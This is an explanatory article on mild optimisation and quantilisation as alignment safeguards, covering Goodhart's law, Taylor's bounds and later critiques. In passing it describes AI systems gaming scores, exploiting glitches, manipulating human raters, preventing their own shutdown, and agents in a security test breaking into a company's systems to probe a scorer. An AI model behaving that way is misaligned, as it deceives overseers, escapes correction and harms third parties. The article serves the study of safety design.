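# Mild optimisation and quantilisation: limiting how hard an AI pursues its goal, and what the limit costs

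## Why pursuing an imperfect goal to the extreme is feared

Mild optimisation is a family of proposals in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Under these proposals, an AI pursues its goal well enough and then stops trying to do better. Proponents expect designers to get the goal somewhat wrong, and they limit how hard the system pursues it so that the error does less damage. Much of the early theory came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow there, set out the most exact version in 2015. Her quantiliser is an agent that picks at random from the better-scoring part of a range of typical actions.

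### The true goal and the proxy goal

Theorists usually describe what an agent pursues with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. Since an action can turn out in several ways, the agent weighs each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is the action, o ranges over the outcomes, and EU(a) is the action's expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser (or maximiser) always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

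The danger arises because U is only a stand-in for what the designers want. The true goal is everything they actually want, including what they forgot to write down, while the proxy goal is the score they managed to give the agent. Taylor's abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of a maximiser whose job is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function gives no weight to whether the market crashes. Suppose ordinary trading would earn it $10 million on average, while a scheme that crashes the market would earn $10.1 million. The maximiser chooses the scheme for the extra $100,000, because its utility function gives the crash a value of zero. It can do this without any malfunction or ill will. The crash is a hidden cost, meaning a harm by the true goal that the proxy goal does not count.

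In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when an objective depends on only k of the world's n variables, an optimiser will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens because a maximiser gives up things its objective leaves out whenever doing so raises its score even slightly, and continues for as long as the score keeps rising. The paper's own example is a system that plans the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Renting computers for a broad search would be fine, but filling the land with robotic laboratories might find the cure faster and do great damage to the biosphere.

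A cleverer system may understand what its designers meant and still choose its actions by the score it was given. Taylor and colleagues expect greater ability to make the problem worse. A program that learns a video game from its score will switch to exploiting a glitch if it discovers that the glitch earns more points than honest play, and abler programs find more glitches. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents were working on the score instead of the skill it was meant to measure, though this does not make them maximisers in the strict sense.

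### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in 1975, when he observed in writing about British monetary policy that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. Goodhart's law now has the broader sense that a measure of something valuable stops tracking it once the measure becomes the target. Alignment Forum's *Goodhart's Law* retells a Soviet story in which planners graded a factory on the number of shoes it made, and the factory was soon making larger numbers of tiny, useless shoes.

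Goodhart's law covers several different failures, only some of which are frightening. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write G for the true goal and M for the proxy. A decision-maker who cannot act on G directly picks a threshold c and keeps only the states of the world in which M is at least c, so raising c means optimising harder. The effect on G depends on why M and G differ.

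In the mildest case, called regressional Goodhart, M is G plus random noise. A very high M is then partly luck, so optimising harder for M leads to disappointment but not disaster. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The team will play worse than a naive extrapolation from height would predict, but still better, on average, than a team of people off the street.

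The main reason for restraint is a failure called extremal Goodhart. As Manheim and Garrabrant define it, people have seen the proxy and the goal go together under ordinary conditions, but pushing the proxy to an extreme may lead to a world so different that the link no longer holds. They describe two ways it can happen.

One danger is that the proxy is oversimplified. Suppose the true value of some quantity s is s − 0.001s³, but the designers have only seen s between 0 and 5 and adopt the proxy M = s. Within that range the proxy is off by at most 0.125, which would pass most tests. A system that pushes s up to 40 scores 40 on the proxy, while the true value is −24.

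The other way is a change of regime, where the relationship people learned holds in the region where they learned it but differs elsewhere. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, G equals M + x when M is at or below some boundary a, and M + y when M is above it. Data from below the boundary will determine x, but no amount of it gives information about y unless something else links the two regions. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this with the relation between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up.

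(There are also causal Goodhart, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain, and adversarial Goodhart, in which other agents deliberately game the measure.)

The extremal form is hard to guard against because it can arrive without warning. *Embedded Agency* points out that the proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation, then fail once optimisation is strong enough to reach a different domain. Tests on a weak system can therefore be a poor guide to how a strong one will behave. Nothing keeps a maximiser near the tested cases, either. The top-scoring option out of an enormous set is unlikely to be something people already do, and options that the proxy overrates are more likely to score highest. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical treatment of quantilisation, makes the same point that aggressive optimisation of a proxy is likely to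 lead outside the familiar domain.

The argument has force because designers cannot check whether the proxy still tracks their goal in the region a very effective search will reach. It does not prove that the proxy must fail there, since Goodhart's law does not determine where a proxy stops working or how bad the results are beyond that point.

### Unusual worlds, for machines and for people

The first worry about unusual worlds is that the AI's own measure of value may fail in them. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns the concept of a screwdriver from 10,000 examples and 10,000 counterexamples, and then has to make one. It might make an extremely tiny screwdriver, because that is cheap and still fits the learned concept. Image classifiers make similar errors in practice. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, recounts an experiment by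 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy with a picture that a classifier correctly labelled a panda at 57% confidence. After they added a tiny pattern to the image, the classifier called it a gibbon at 99%. An input can thus look normal to a person and still be "unusual" if it differs from the training examples in some respect that affects the learned measure.

The second version of the worry is that human review of the AI's proposals, the obvious safeguard, may fail in the same places. *Embedded Agency* asks whether any fixed set of prior beliefs could be trusted to spot the flaws in proposals that a strong optimiser has selected for looking good to those same beliefs, and it answers no for human judgement. Searching a vast number of plans for the one that most impresses a given judge selects for the judge's blind spots as well as the plan's merits, so an AI whose judgements of value matched a human's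 perfectly would still have the problem. The MIRI talk gives a more everyday example, a system that is rewarded when a human likes its stories. It may plagiarise, because copying is often easier than detecting a copy, and a much smarter system might manipulate the reader into giving a high mark.

Even without manipulation, people may be poor judges of very strange things. Taylor and colleagues note that a human labeller may find "weird" training examples hard to classify correctly.

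The evidence is stronger for the version about learned classifiers, whose failures researchers can produce at will. The version about people rests on argument, since *Embedded Agency* offers no experiment on how fast human judgement degrades. Someone who can take a month, ask colleagues and refuse is also probably harder to fool than an image classifier. But if the claim about people is right, it is the more serious one, because learning human values better would not fix the problem.

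### Painting one car pink

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the standard example of mild optimisation in *Mild optimization*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for alignment concepts. Someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, rather than going on to fill the galaxies with pink cars or improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

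A modest goal does not by itself limit an agent's effort, because the agent may carry on after the car is pink to make success more certain. Suppose the utility function is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further cars add nothing. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 still ranks above one that succeeds with probability 0.999, and spare cars, better sensors and stronger locks on the garage may each raise the probability further. The MIRI talk gives the example of a robot that makes a sandwich. Walking over and making it works 99.9% of the time, and most of the remaining risk might be that a human switches the robot off. Preventing that could raise the figure to 99.9999%.

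A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected score passes a set threshold, such as a 95% chance of a pink car. The term goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea for advanced AI. Satisficing removes the pressure to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, but, as Bostrom acknowledges, it does not rule out extreme plans, because they pass the threshold too. Taylor and colleagues describe a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physics allows, which would meet the requirement. Satisficing works if the search finds easy plans first, but the definition does not ensure this.

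Mild optimisation limits how hard an agent pursues its objective, whatever that objective contains. This differs from an impact measure, which is meant to limit side effects by adding a penalty to the objective for changing the world more than the task requires. In one scheme, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, the system predicts some key features of the world if it acts and if it does nothing, and is penalised for the distance between the two predictions. But the agent can then minimise the penalty as aggressively as a maximiser raises a score. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that builds someone a house and then keeps the owner out, because a person living there would go on to affect the economy. Arbital recommends combining mild optimisation with an impact measure, partly because a subtly flawed measure is more likely to hold up if the agent does not optimise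 it as hard as it can.

Rough forms of mildness already exist. Engineers stop a training run early so that the model does not fit quirks of its data, and makers of chess programs limit how deeply their programs search to give human players a decent game. Taylor and colleagues add that many AI systems were mild only because they were weak, and that this protection disappears as they improve.

### Typical behaviour as a yardstick

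Satisficing does not distinguish normal plans from other acceptable ones. A base distribution adds this distinction by assigning a probability to each possible action. Designers take it to describe typical and fairly safe behaviour, for example how likely a human would be to take each action, but they need not vouch for every action on it. *Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely fine even though nobody has inspected it. The agent's restraint can then be measured by how far its choices depart from the base distribution.

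Developers of language models use two methods of this kind, both of which take an existing model as the reference. A KL penalty is a training term that penalises a model for its average distance from the reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. This distance, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is under the new model than under the reference model, averaged over the new model's outputs. Training raises the average score minus β times this distance, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour.

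Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from an unmodified model and keeps the one that scores highest on the proxy goal. Setting n = 1 gives the model's ordinary behaviour, and a larger n applies more optimisation pressure. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses an abstract form of the same rule, among other decision procedures, in which the decision-maker draws k options at random and chooses the best.

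### What restraint gives up

Using typical behaviour as the standard for an AI's actions makes unusual actions rare, whether they are terrible or excellent. Designers who could reliably tell the two apart would have little need for such a standard. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement of Taylor's paper that agents that look for good strategies instead of the best ones seem less likely to find extraordinary ones, which reduces both the benefits and the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

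Limiting how hard an AI pursues its goal is meant to reduce the chance of extreme harm, but it also reduces the chance of extreme benefit. How much that loss matters depends partly on the task. The MIRI talk is about limited tasks, such as curing cancer or building a million houses. It expresses the hope that AIs limited in this way would be enough to prevent global catastrophes, after which people could build more ambitious systems with less time pressure. Critics who care about the longer run object that the best futures may be very improbable by present standards, so the added safety may not be worth the lost chance of reaching them. Others doubt that the limit adds much safety at all.

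## The case for choosing among typical actions

Designers often know how much harm people do when they go about a task in the usual ways, even when they cannot write down their true goal. For example, people trade shares every day, and markets seldom crash. Taylor's proposed quantiliser relies on this record to limit its expected harm, without anyone having to specify in advance what the harm would be.

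### The procedure

An action here can be as small as one trade or as large as a plan for the year. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, meaning its probability under the base distribution. The designers pick a fraction q between 0 and 1, and the quantiliser then works as follows:

1. It estimates each action's expected utility on the proxy goal.
2. It ranks the actions from best to worst.
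3. It goes down the ranking, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
4. It picks one of the actions it has passed at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action a, then

Q(a) = γ(a) / q, if a is in the top fraction q

Q(a) = 0, otherwise

The kept actions have a total probability of q under the base distribution, so dividing their probabilities by q makes them add up to 1.

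Suppose a human trader leaves the account alone 50% of the time (score 1), buys an index fund 30% of the time (score 2), buys shares after careful research 15% of the time (score 3) and makes a bold but legal bet 5% of the time (score 4). A quantiliser with q = 0.2 keeps only the last two options. It buys researched shares with probability 0.15/0.2, or 75%, and makes the bold bet with probability 0.05/0.2, or 25%. At q = 0.1, the cutoff falls within the researched shares, so the bold bet gets probability 0.05/0.1, or 50%, and the researched shares get the remaining 50%. An action at the cutoff always gets probability γ(a)/q or less, so the proofs below still hold.

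The fraction q measures probability, not the number of actions, so a million bizarre plans that a human would almost never try may together make up less of the top tenth than one sensible plan.

At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only among actions with some base probability. A quantiliser based on a human never takes an action that the human would never take. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, in which the utility function supplies new and useful ideas and the base distribution keeps the agent to safer, more predictable actions.

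### The 1/q bound

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a. Taylor suggests measuring it as the amount by which a leaves the world worse than doing nothing would, judged by the true goal, with a cost of zero if a leaves things no worse. Her first result holds for any cost function that is never negative, including one that nobody knows:

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

The proof takes one line. The quantiliser gives every action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative, and adding up over all actions gives

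Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

A 0.1-quantiliser therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times. If the cost is 1 for crashing the market and 0 for everything else, the expected cost is the probability of a crash. Suppose a human trader would choose the crash scheme from the previous section once in a billion decisions. If the scheme tops the ranking, a maximiser chooses it every time, while a 0.1-quantiliser still chooses it at most once in a hundred million decisions.

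The agent reaches the bound only when all the harmful actions are among those it keeps. If an action's harm were unrelated to its rank, a quantiliser would cause the same expected harm as the people it imitates.

MIRI's examples are plans that score well but that people would find absurd. An AI told to cure cancer could reduce cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. An AI with almost any large goal could have reason to seize resources. If such plans are rare in the base distribution, a quantiliser will seldom choose them.

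The bound also helps answer an objection to satisficing, that a satisficer might build a maximiser and hand over the task, since a maximiser is very likely to pass the threshold. MIRI argues that delegating to a maximiser is not necessarily a good way to quantilise, because a base distribution may give that step a tiny probability. That probability depends on the job. Writing programs that optimise something is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so a quantiliser that imitates AI researchers would have less protection. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents.

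### Why no other strategy does better

Many other strategies could satisfy the same bound. Taylor also proves that none of them has a higher expected score on the proxy goal than the quantiliser.

Take any strategy S whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for every non-negative cost function. Now choose any single action b and consider the cost function that puts all the cost on it, with c(b) = 1/γ(b) and zero everywhere else. The base distribution's expected cost is γ(b) × 1/γ(b), which is 1. The expected cost of S is S(b)/γ(b). The guarantee requires this to be no more than 1/q, so

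S(b) ≤ γ(b) / q

Since b could have been any action, every action has this cap. (If γ(b) is zero, put a cost of 1 on b. The base distribution's expected cost is then zero, so S must never choose b.)

The highest-scoring strategy that respects the caps gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the second best, and so on until the total reaches 1. This happens exactly when the actions used have a combined base probability of q, so this strategy is the quantiliser. Any strategy within the caps that has a different expected score leaves room under the cap of a better action while giving probability to a worse one, so moving probability from the worse to the better would raise its score.

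The proof also explains why the agent has to choose at random. A designer might instead add a bonus for typical actions to the proxy score and have the agent take the single action with the highest total. If that action has a base probability of one in a thousand, the agent has made it a thousand times as likely, and all the hidden cost might come from that action. When actions vary continuously, as with the exact force on a robot's joint, any one action may have a base probability of zero. Ryan Carey (2019), a researcher at Oxford, points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the possible loss then has no limit. Carey adds that published methods for combining imitation with reward-seeking generally used such weighted sums, and that their inventors had not designed them to cope with errors in the reward.

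### How far to lower q

A smaller q raises the proxy score and loosens the bound on harm. Suppose that 90% of base actions score 10 on the proxy goal. Almost all of the other 10% score 30, and neither group does any harm. The remaining one in a million base actions scores 1,000 but does hidden harm of 1,000,000, so its true value is −999,000.

| q | Chance of the harmful action | Expected proxy score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
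|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.0 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 30.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 30.1 | 100 | −70 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 31.0 | 1,000 | −969 |
| Maximiser | Certain | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | −999,000 |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 is worthwhile because it removes all the actions that score 10, raising the proxy score by 18 and the expected hidden cost by only 9. No mediocre actions are left to remove after that, so halving q to 0.05 adds about 0.01 to the proxy score and 10 to the expected hidden cost. The best setting is therefore q = 0.1, and anything below about 0.053 is worse than plain imitation.

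The designers cannot see this from the proxy score, which rises all the way down the table. The proxy scores would also be the same if the rare action did a different amount of harm, but the best value of q would change. If the action were harmless, the designers should maximise and get 1,000. If it did harm of 10,000,000, imitation would have a true value of 2 and the 0.1-quantiliser a true value of −70, so the designers should not select at all.

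Watching the agent work may not help much either. At q = 0.01, it takes the harmful action once in 10,000 decisions on average. If designers ran a thousand trials and correctly judged each result by the true goal, they would have about a 90% chance of never seeing that action. In that case, they would record an average true value of 30 for a system whose real average is −70.

In principle, the designers could calculate q by dividing the base distribution's expected hidden cost by the highest expected cost they will accept. A base cost of 1 and a limit of 10 give q = 0.1. But if the real base cost is ten times their estimate, the same q allows an expected cost of up to 100. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how they would estimate the base cost or choose the limit.

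Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) face the same difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which uses a version of quantilisation for agents whose reward signal may be wrong. Someone has to supply the agent's threshold, and the paper lists as an open problem whether the agent could adjust it as it gains experience.

Skipping the very top of the ranking, where the most suspicious actions are, is an improvement only if the designers know something about where the harm is. The band from the 85th to the 95th percentile holds a tenth of the base probability, just as the top tenth does, so it has the same tenfold bound on harm and usually a lower proxy score. In the example, choosing from the 90th to the 99th percentile would give a true value of 30 with no harm. Extremal Goodhart is a reason to expect harm near the top, so a designer might reasonably skip it.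 But Taylor's theorem makes no assumption about where the harm lies, and without such an assumption there is no reason to prefer the lower band.

### An adversary who chooses the true goal

Taylor later gave a second argument for quantilisers, which starts from Goodhart's law and treats the proxy as an estimate of the true goal. Let U(a) be an action's proxy score and V(a) its true value. The designers trust the estimate for typical actions, in the sense that the average gap between U and V, weighted by the base distribution, is at most some number k. They know nothing else about V.

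Imagine a game in which the agent announces its strategy S, and an adversary then chooses V to make the result as bad as possible without exceeding an average gap of k. The agent can also decline to act, which has a value of zero.

The adversary has no reason to make any action better than its proxy score, since that would use up part of the permitted gap and help the agent. So it only subtracts value, and the best place to subtract it is the action whose probability the agent has multiplied the most. If the agent has made some action ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, the adversary can put the whole gap there and cost the agent 10k. The agent's guaranteed value is therefore

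(expected U under S) − k × (the largest value of S(a)/γ(a))

By Taylor's optimality theorem, the q-quantiliser has the highest expected U of any policy that multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q. The agent should therefore be a quantiliser, with q chosen to maximise expected U minus k/q. If the maximum is negative, the agent should do nothing.

The table above shows this game for k = 1, because the example puts all the hidden cost on one top-ranked action, as an adversary would. The best choice depends on k. With k below about 0.001, the agent should take the action that scores 1,000. Between 0.001 and about 2, the best q is 0.1. From 2 to 12 the agent should imitate, and above 12 it should do nothing.

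These ranges make choosing q look less hopeless, since designers who are wrong about k by a factor of a hundred might still pick the right q. But the example tolerates unusually large errors because its scores fall into three widely separated groups. If scores rose smoothly, the best q would change steadily with k, and errors in estimating k would matter more.

The argument is useful even if there is no real adversary, because a search that favours overrated actions has some of the same effect. Still, planning against an adversary is pessimistic. Most errors in a proxy are probably not in the worst possible place, so an agent that plans for the worst case will often be more cautious than necessary and give up value it could have had safely.

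### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

Taylor's bound assumes that the things the proxy leaves out can only make matters worse. Carey's model drops this assumption. An action's true value is the proxy score plus a hidden effect, which may be positive or negative. The model requires only that the hidden effect average at least −k over the human demonstrations that serve as the base distribution. The reasoning is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it in the demonstrations. Carey then looks for the strategy with the highest expected true value under the worst hidden effect that meets this requirement.

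The answer depends on how good or bad a hidden effect can be. The table applies Carey's results to the same three groups of actions, with k = 1 and a maximiser limited to actions in the base distribution.

| What hidden effects can be | Maximiser's guarantee | 0.1-quantiliser's guarantee | Imitator's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harmful | −999,000 | 20 | 11 |
| Harm of at most 100, any benefit | 900 | −70 | 11 |
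| Harm of at most 10,000, any benefit | −9,000 | −9,970 | 11 |
| Any harm, any benefit | None | None | 11 |

When hidden effects can only be harmful, Carey's result matches Taylor's, and a quantiliser has the best guarantee. One of Carey's test cases is a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. A designer who dislikes this trick values the score minus a penalty for using it, so the hidden effect is negative or zero.

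Carey extends the result to hidden benefits of up to m per action. The quantiliser's guarantee becomes its expected proxy score, minus k/q, minus a further m(1 − q)/q. This last term can be large even when m is small. Suppose each of the ordinary actions that score 10 has a hidden benefit of 2. The top tenth of actions can then have an average hidden harm of 28 while the hidden effects across all the demonstrations still average only −1. A 0.1-quantiliser chooses only from that top tenth, so it takes on the harm without the offsetting benefits. Its guarantee drops from 20 to 2, while the imitator's stays at 11. In this example, quantilising has the better guarantee only if hidden benefits are no larger than about 1, which is small next to scores of 10 and 30.

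A quantiliser does badly in a different way when hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not. Suppose no action can do more than 100 of hidden harm. A maximiser is then guaranteed at least 1,000 − 100 = 900. A 0.1-quantiliser may suffer the full loss of 100 on every action it keeps, because a hidden benefit of 10 on each discarded action would keep the demonstrations' average at −1. It risks the same loss as the maximiser, with a much lower score to offset it. If the possible loss is 10,000 instead, the maximiser's guarantee falls to −9,000 and imitation is the better choice, but the quantiliser's guarantee is still the worst of the three.

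(As printed, Carey's theorem for this case claims that some hidden effect holds any strategy below both the maximiser's guarantee and the imitator's. That cannot be right, because whichever of the two has the higher guarantee is itself a strategy. The proof does establish that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of the two, and Carey's conclusion needs only that.)

If hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitation has any guarantee, because every other strategy takes some actions more often than the demonstrators did and others less often. Suppose each action in the bottom nine tenths has a hidden benefit of B and each action in the top tenth has a hidden harm of 9B. Over the demonstrations these cancel, since 0.9 × B equals 0.1 × 9B. A 0.1-quantiliser takes only actions from the top tenth, so it causes a hidden harm of 9B, which has no upper limit.

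This last case is the natural one to assume for an AI with broad, open-ended tasks, since ordinary actions can have large good and bad consequences that nobody traces. Taylor's paper acknowledges the problem, and MIRI summarises it by saying that quantilisers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The first case is more plausible for a narrow job in which the designers can name the benefit they want and mainly worry about damage along the way.

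Carey's results are about guarantees, so a quantiliser without one may still do well. There is usually no particular reason to expect the unlucky case in which every discarded action is actually very good and every kept one very bad. Carey expects quantilisation to be useful in more cases than the theory covers, for example when the proxy is fairly close to the true goal. The theory still gives designers a reason to check, before they use a quantiliser, whether the demonstrators were doing some good that the score does not measure and that selecting by score would remove.

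### Where the base distribution would come from

The bound compares a quantiliser with its base distribution, so it is only as reassuring as that distribution. Nobody knows how to write down a full list of human actions with their probabilities. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes learning the distribution instead. A developer would train a language model on human writing, then ask it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. Each answer would be a sample from the base distribution.

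Asking for a good person might work reasonably well, but some of the people in the data only think of themselves as good. The developer might also ask for a good and extremely capable person, to get more impressive plans. That changes the base distribution, and the 1/q bound doesn't protect against the change. A 0.1-quantiliser built on very capable people is at most ten times as harmful as those people, who may do more damage than average ones.

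The essay concludes that quantilising adds little to the safety of such a model, because making the agent more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A reply objects that a quantiliser is supposed to be safer than a system that searches freely for the best score, not safer than the model it samples from. The reply is right about what Taylor's theorem guarantees. It also limits the claim to tasks where the base distribution is safe and a fairly large q is enough to succeed.

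A developer who can sample from a model can approximate a quantiliser by drawing many outputs, ranking them by proxy score and picking one at random from the top fraction q. A method that needs fewer samples is to draw 1/q outputs and keep the best, which is best-of-n sampling with n = 1/q. This satisfies the same bound on harm, because the chance that an output appears in n draws is at most n times its base probability, and the agent can only choose outputs that appear. But best-of-10 will sometimes choose an action that a 0.1-quantiliser would reject, because there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of the ten draws falls in the top tenth.

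Sampling takes more computing power as q falls. At q = 0.001, each decision requires about a thousand outputs. According to the essay, developers would probably do better to spend that computing power on a larger model. The reply suggests reducing the computation by training a second model on the selected outputs so that it produces similar ones directly.

Sampling is not always necessary. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* considers an agent that makes a series of decisions in a world with finitely many states, where what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Kosoy replaces the unknown cost of a single action with an unknown penalty at each step. She proves that the best restrained policy can decide by looking only at the present state, as an ordinary optimal policy can, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding it. In this setting, quantilising is not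 fundamentally harder than maximising. Her result relies on an assumption about how penalties at different steps are related, and without such an assumption the protection can weaken over repeated decisions.

The tasks that worry alignment researchers are much less tidy than this. *Quantilization*, an entry in an online reference on alignment, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

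### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper also proposes a variant, targeted-impact quantilisation, to get more of the benefit of maximising without a matching increase in harm. According to MIRI's summary, the designers require the quantiliser to have low impact only within a restricted domain that they specify. With a stock-trading AI, they might want an unusually large effect on the account balance but an ordinary effect on the rest of the economy.

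This would be valuable if it worked, because the basic bound does not distinguish between the effects designers want and the ones they fear. But *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reports that the variant's final condition looked the same as an ordinary quantiliser's, so it seemed to produce the same algorithm and offer no improvement. The essay acknowledges that this might be a misunderstanding.

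If the algorithm is the same, the agent takes the same actions with the same probabilities, so relabelling some of their effects as intended cannot make them safer. Relabelling could, however, change the designers' estimate of the danger. If they have good reason to think that a large trading profit is harmless in itself and that all the harm comes through effects outside the account, they need to worry only about how typical those outside effects are. The trader's crash scheme shows how important that assumption is, because the extra profit there comes from the crash.

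## The case for letting uncertainty about the goal set the restraint

A quantiliser with a fixed q is equally restrained however much its designers know about the true goal. With q = 0.1, it can make an option up to ten times as likely both when packing boxes, where the score misses little, and when planning a city's water supply, where the score may miss a lot. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2023 setting q by measuring how reliable the agent's value estimates are. Stuart Armstrong goes further and argues that an agent needs no separate restraint if it fully accounts for its uncertainty about what its designers wanted.

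### From measured error to a value of q

Gillen's agent chooses among whole plans. For each plan π, it has a learned probability distribution, φ, over what the plan might be worth on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than a single score. A developer might train φ on examples of people doing a task well and badly, together with human ratings of the results.

The developer then tests φ on rated plans that were not in the training data. If V(π) is a plan's true value, the penalty for that plan is −log φ(V(π) | π), which is small if φ considered the true value likely and large if it considered it unlikely. A generalisation bound is a ceiling B on the average penalty over all plans from the base distribution γ, including the ones nobody tested:

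E_{π∼γ}[−log φ(V(π) | π)] ≤ B

Standard statistical inequalities give such a ceiling by adding a margin to the test average to allow for luck in the choice of test plans.

This ceiling covers typical plans, but the agent will favour untypical ones, so Gillen extends it with the same step that proves the 1/q bound. He adds a constant C to keep the penalty from falling below zero and treats the result as a cost. If the agent makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as before, then

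average penalty on the agent's plans + C ≤ (B + C) / q

With B + C = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1 at q = 0.5 and 10 at q = 0.05. The agent considers every way of assigning true values to plans within this limit, and chooses the mix of plans with the best average value in the worst case. A lower q gives it better-looking plans but also allows larger errors, and the best q balances the two. Taylor's argument from an adversary has the same structure, but it requires the designers to supply the size of the error themselves.

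When φ improves, B falls and the agent pushes harder. The number of rated plans limits how far this can go. Suppose developers test φ on 10,000 plans, want to be 99% sure of their ceiling and use Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest for the purpose. The allowance for luck is then about 1.5% of the largest possible penalty. Dividing by q magnifies it, so at q = 0.015 the ceiling is as high as the largest possible penalty even if φ did perfectly in the test, and the bound excludes nothing. To make q ten times smaller, the developers would need a hundred times as many rated plans. (Sharper inequalities do better when the measured errors are very small.)

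Developers can also derive an upper bound on error from theory, without a separate test, but the bound may be well above the actual error. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% for a classifier of handwritten digits whose actual error is around 1.8%. An agent that relied on such a bound would be much more cautious than necessary.

### Less ambition where the estimates are poor

An agent of this kind becomes less ambitious in unfamiliar territory because φ is more spread out there, which leaves more room for a plan to be worse than it looks. For simplicity, suppose the bound allows each plan's true value to be up to two standard deviations below its estimate.

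| Plans | Share of base distribution | Estimated value | Standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Skilled | 9% | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Exotic | 1% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A 0.1-quantiliser picks a skilled plan 90% of the time and an exotic one 10% of the time. Its average estimate is 0.72 and its average worst case is 0.57. Discarding the exotic plans lowers the average estimate to 0.70 but improves the average worst case to 0.60. The drawback is that skilled plans make up only 9% of the base distribution, so each becomes about 11 times as likely as it was there, instead of 10 times.

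Taylor's theorem gives no reason for such a cut, because it assumes nothing about where the proxy fails. Gillen's φ adds the information that some estimates are much less reliable than others. If the unreliable ones are at the top, the agent should cut them off.

The table is only a sketch, because in Gillen's full calculation the worst-case values depend on which mix of plans the agent chooses. A commenter on his proposal argued that the agent would still always keep some set of plans and pick among them in proportion to the base distribution, because any other mix would leave room to move probability from a worse plan to a better one. Gillen agreed, and compared the result to a quantiliser that ranks plans by their worst case instead of their estimate.

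If designers know the exact statistical pattern of the errors in the proxy score, the agent may not need to randomise. A team led by Gillen at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, worked through several such cases in *AISC team report* (2023). In one, true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the size of the typical error varies at random from plan to plan. A moderately high proxy score then suggests a better plan, but an enormous one almost certainly comes from a plan with a large error, so the expected true value falls back towards the average for all plans. The agent should therefore choose a plan with a moderately high score rather than the one with the highest score.

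Even a moderate proxy score can be misleading. The team also tried errors that cluster around −1, 0 and 1, with the same range of true values. In that case, a proxy score of 0.4 probably means a true value near 0.4, while a score of 0.6 probably means a true value near −0.4 plus an error of 1. Gillen warns that such calculations can be very sensitive to small mistakes about how the errors are distributed.

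### Objections to a measured limit

One commenter replied to Gillen that almost every way of restraining an agent is optimal against some imagined adversary. Training with a KL penalty, for example, is the best defence against an adversary who can alter the reward within a certain limit. A proof that a method is optimal in this sense is therefore not very informative until someone shows that the adversary resembles the errors designers face. Gillen accepted this, but answered that his adversary is the relevant one because its power depends on a quantity that developers can measure instead of guess.

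That answer is only as reliable as the measurement. The ratings come from people, so a harm that the raters cannot see will not count against φ. If φ also leaves out that harm, it could still predict the ratings almost perfectly, giving a low B and an agent under little restraint.

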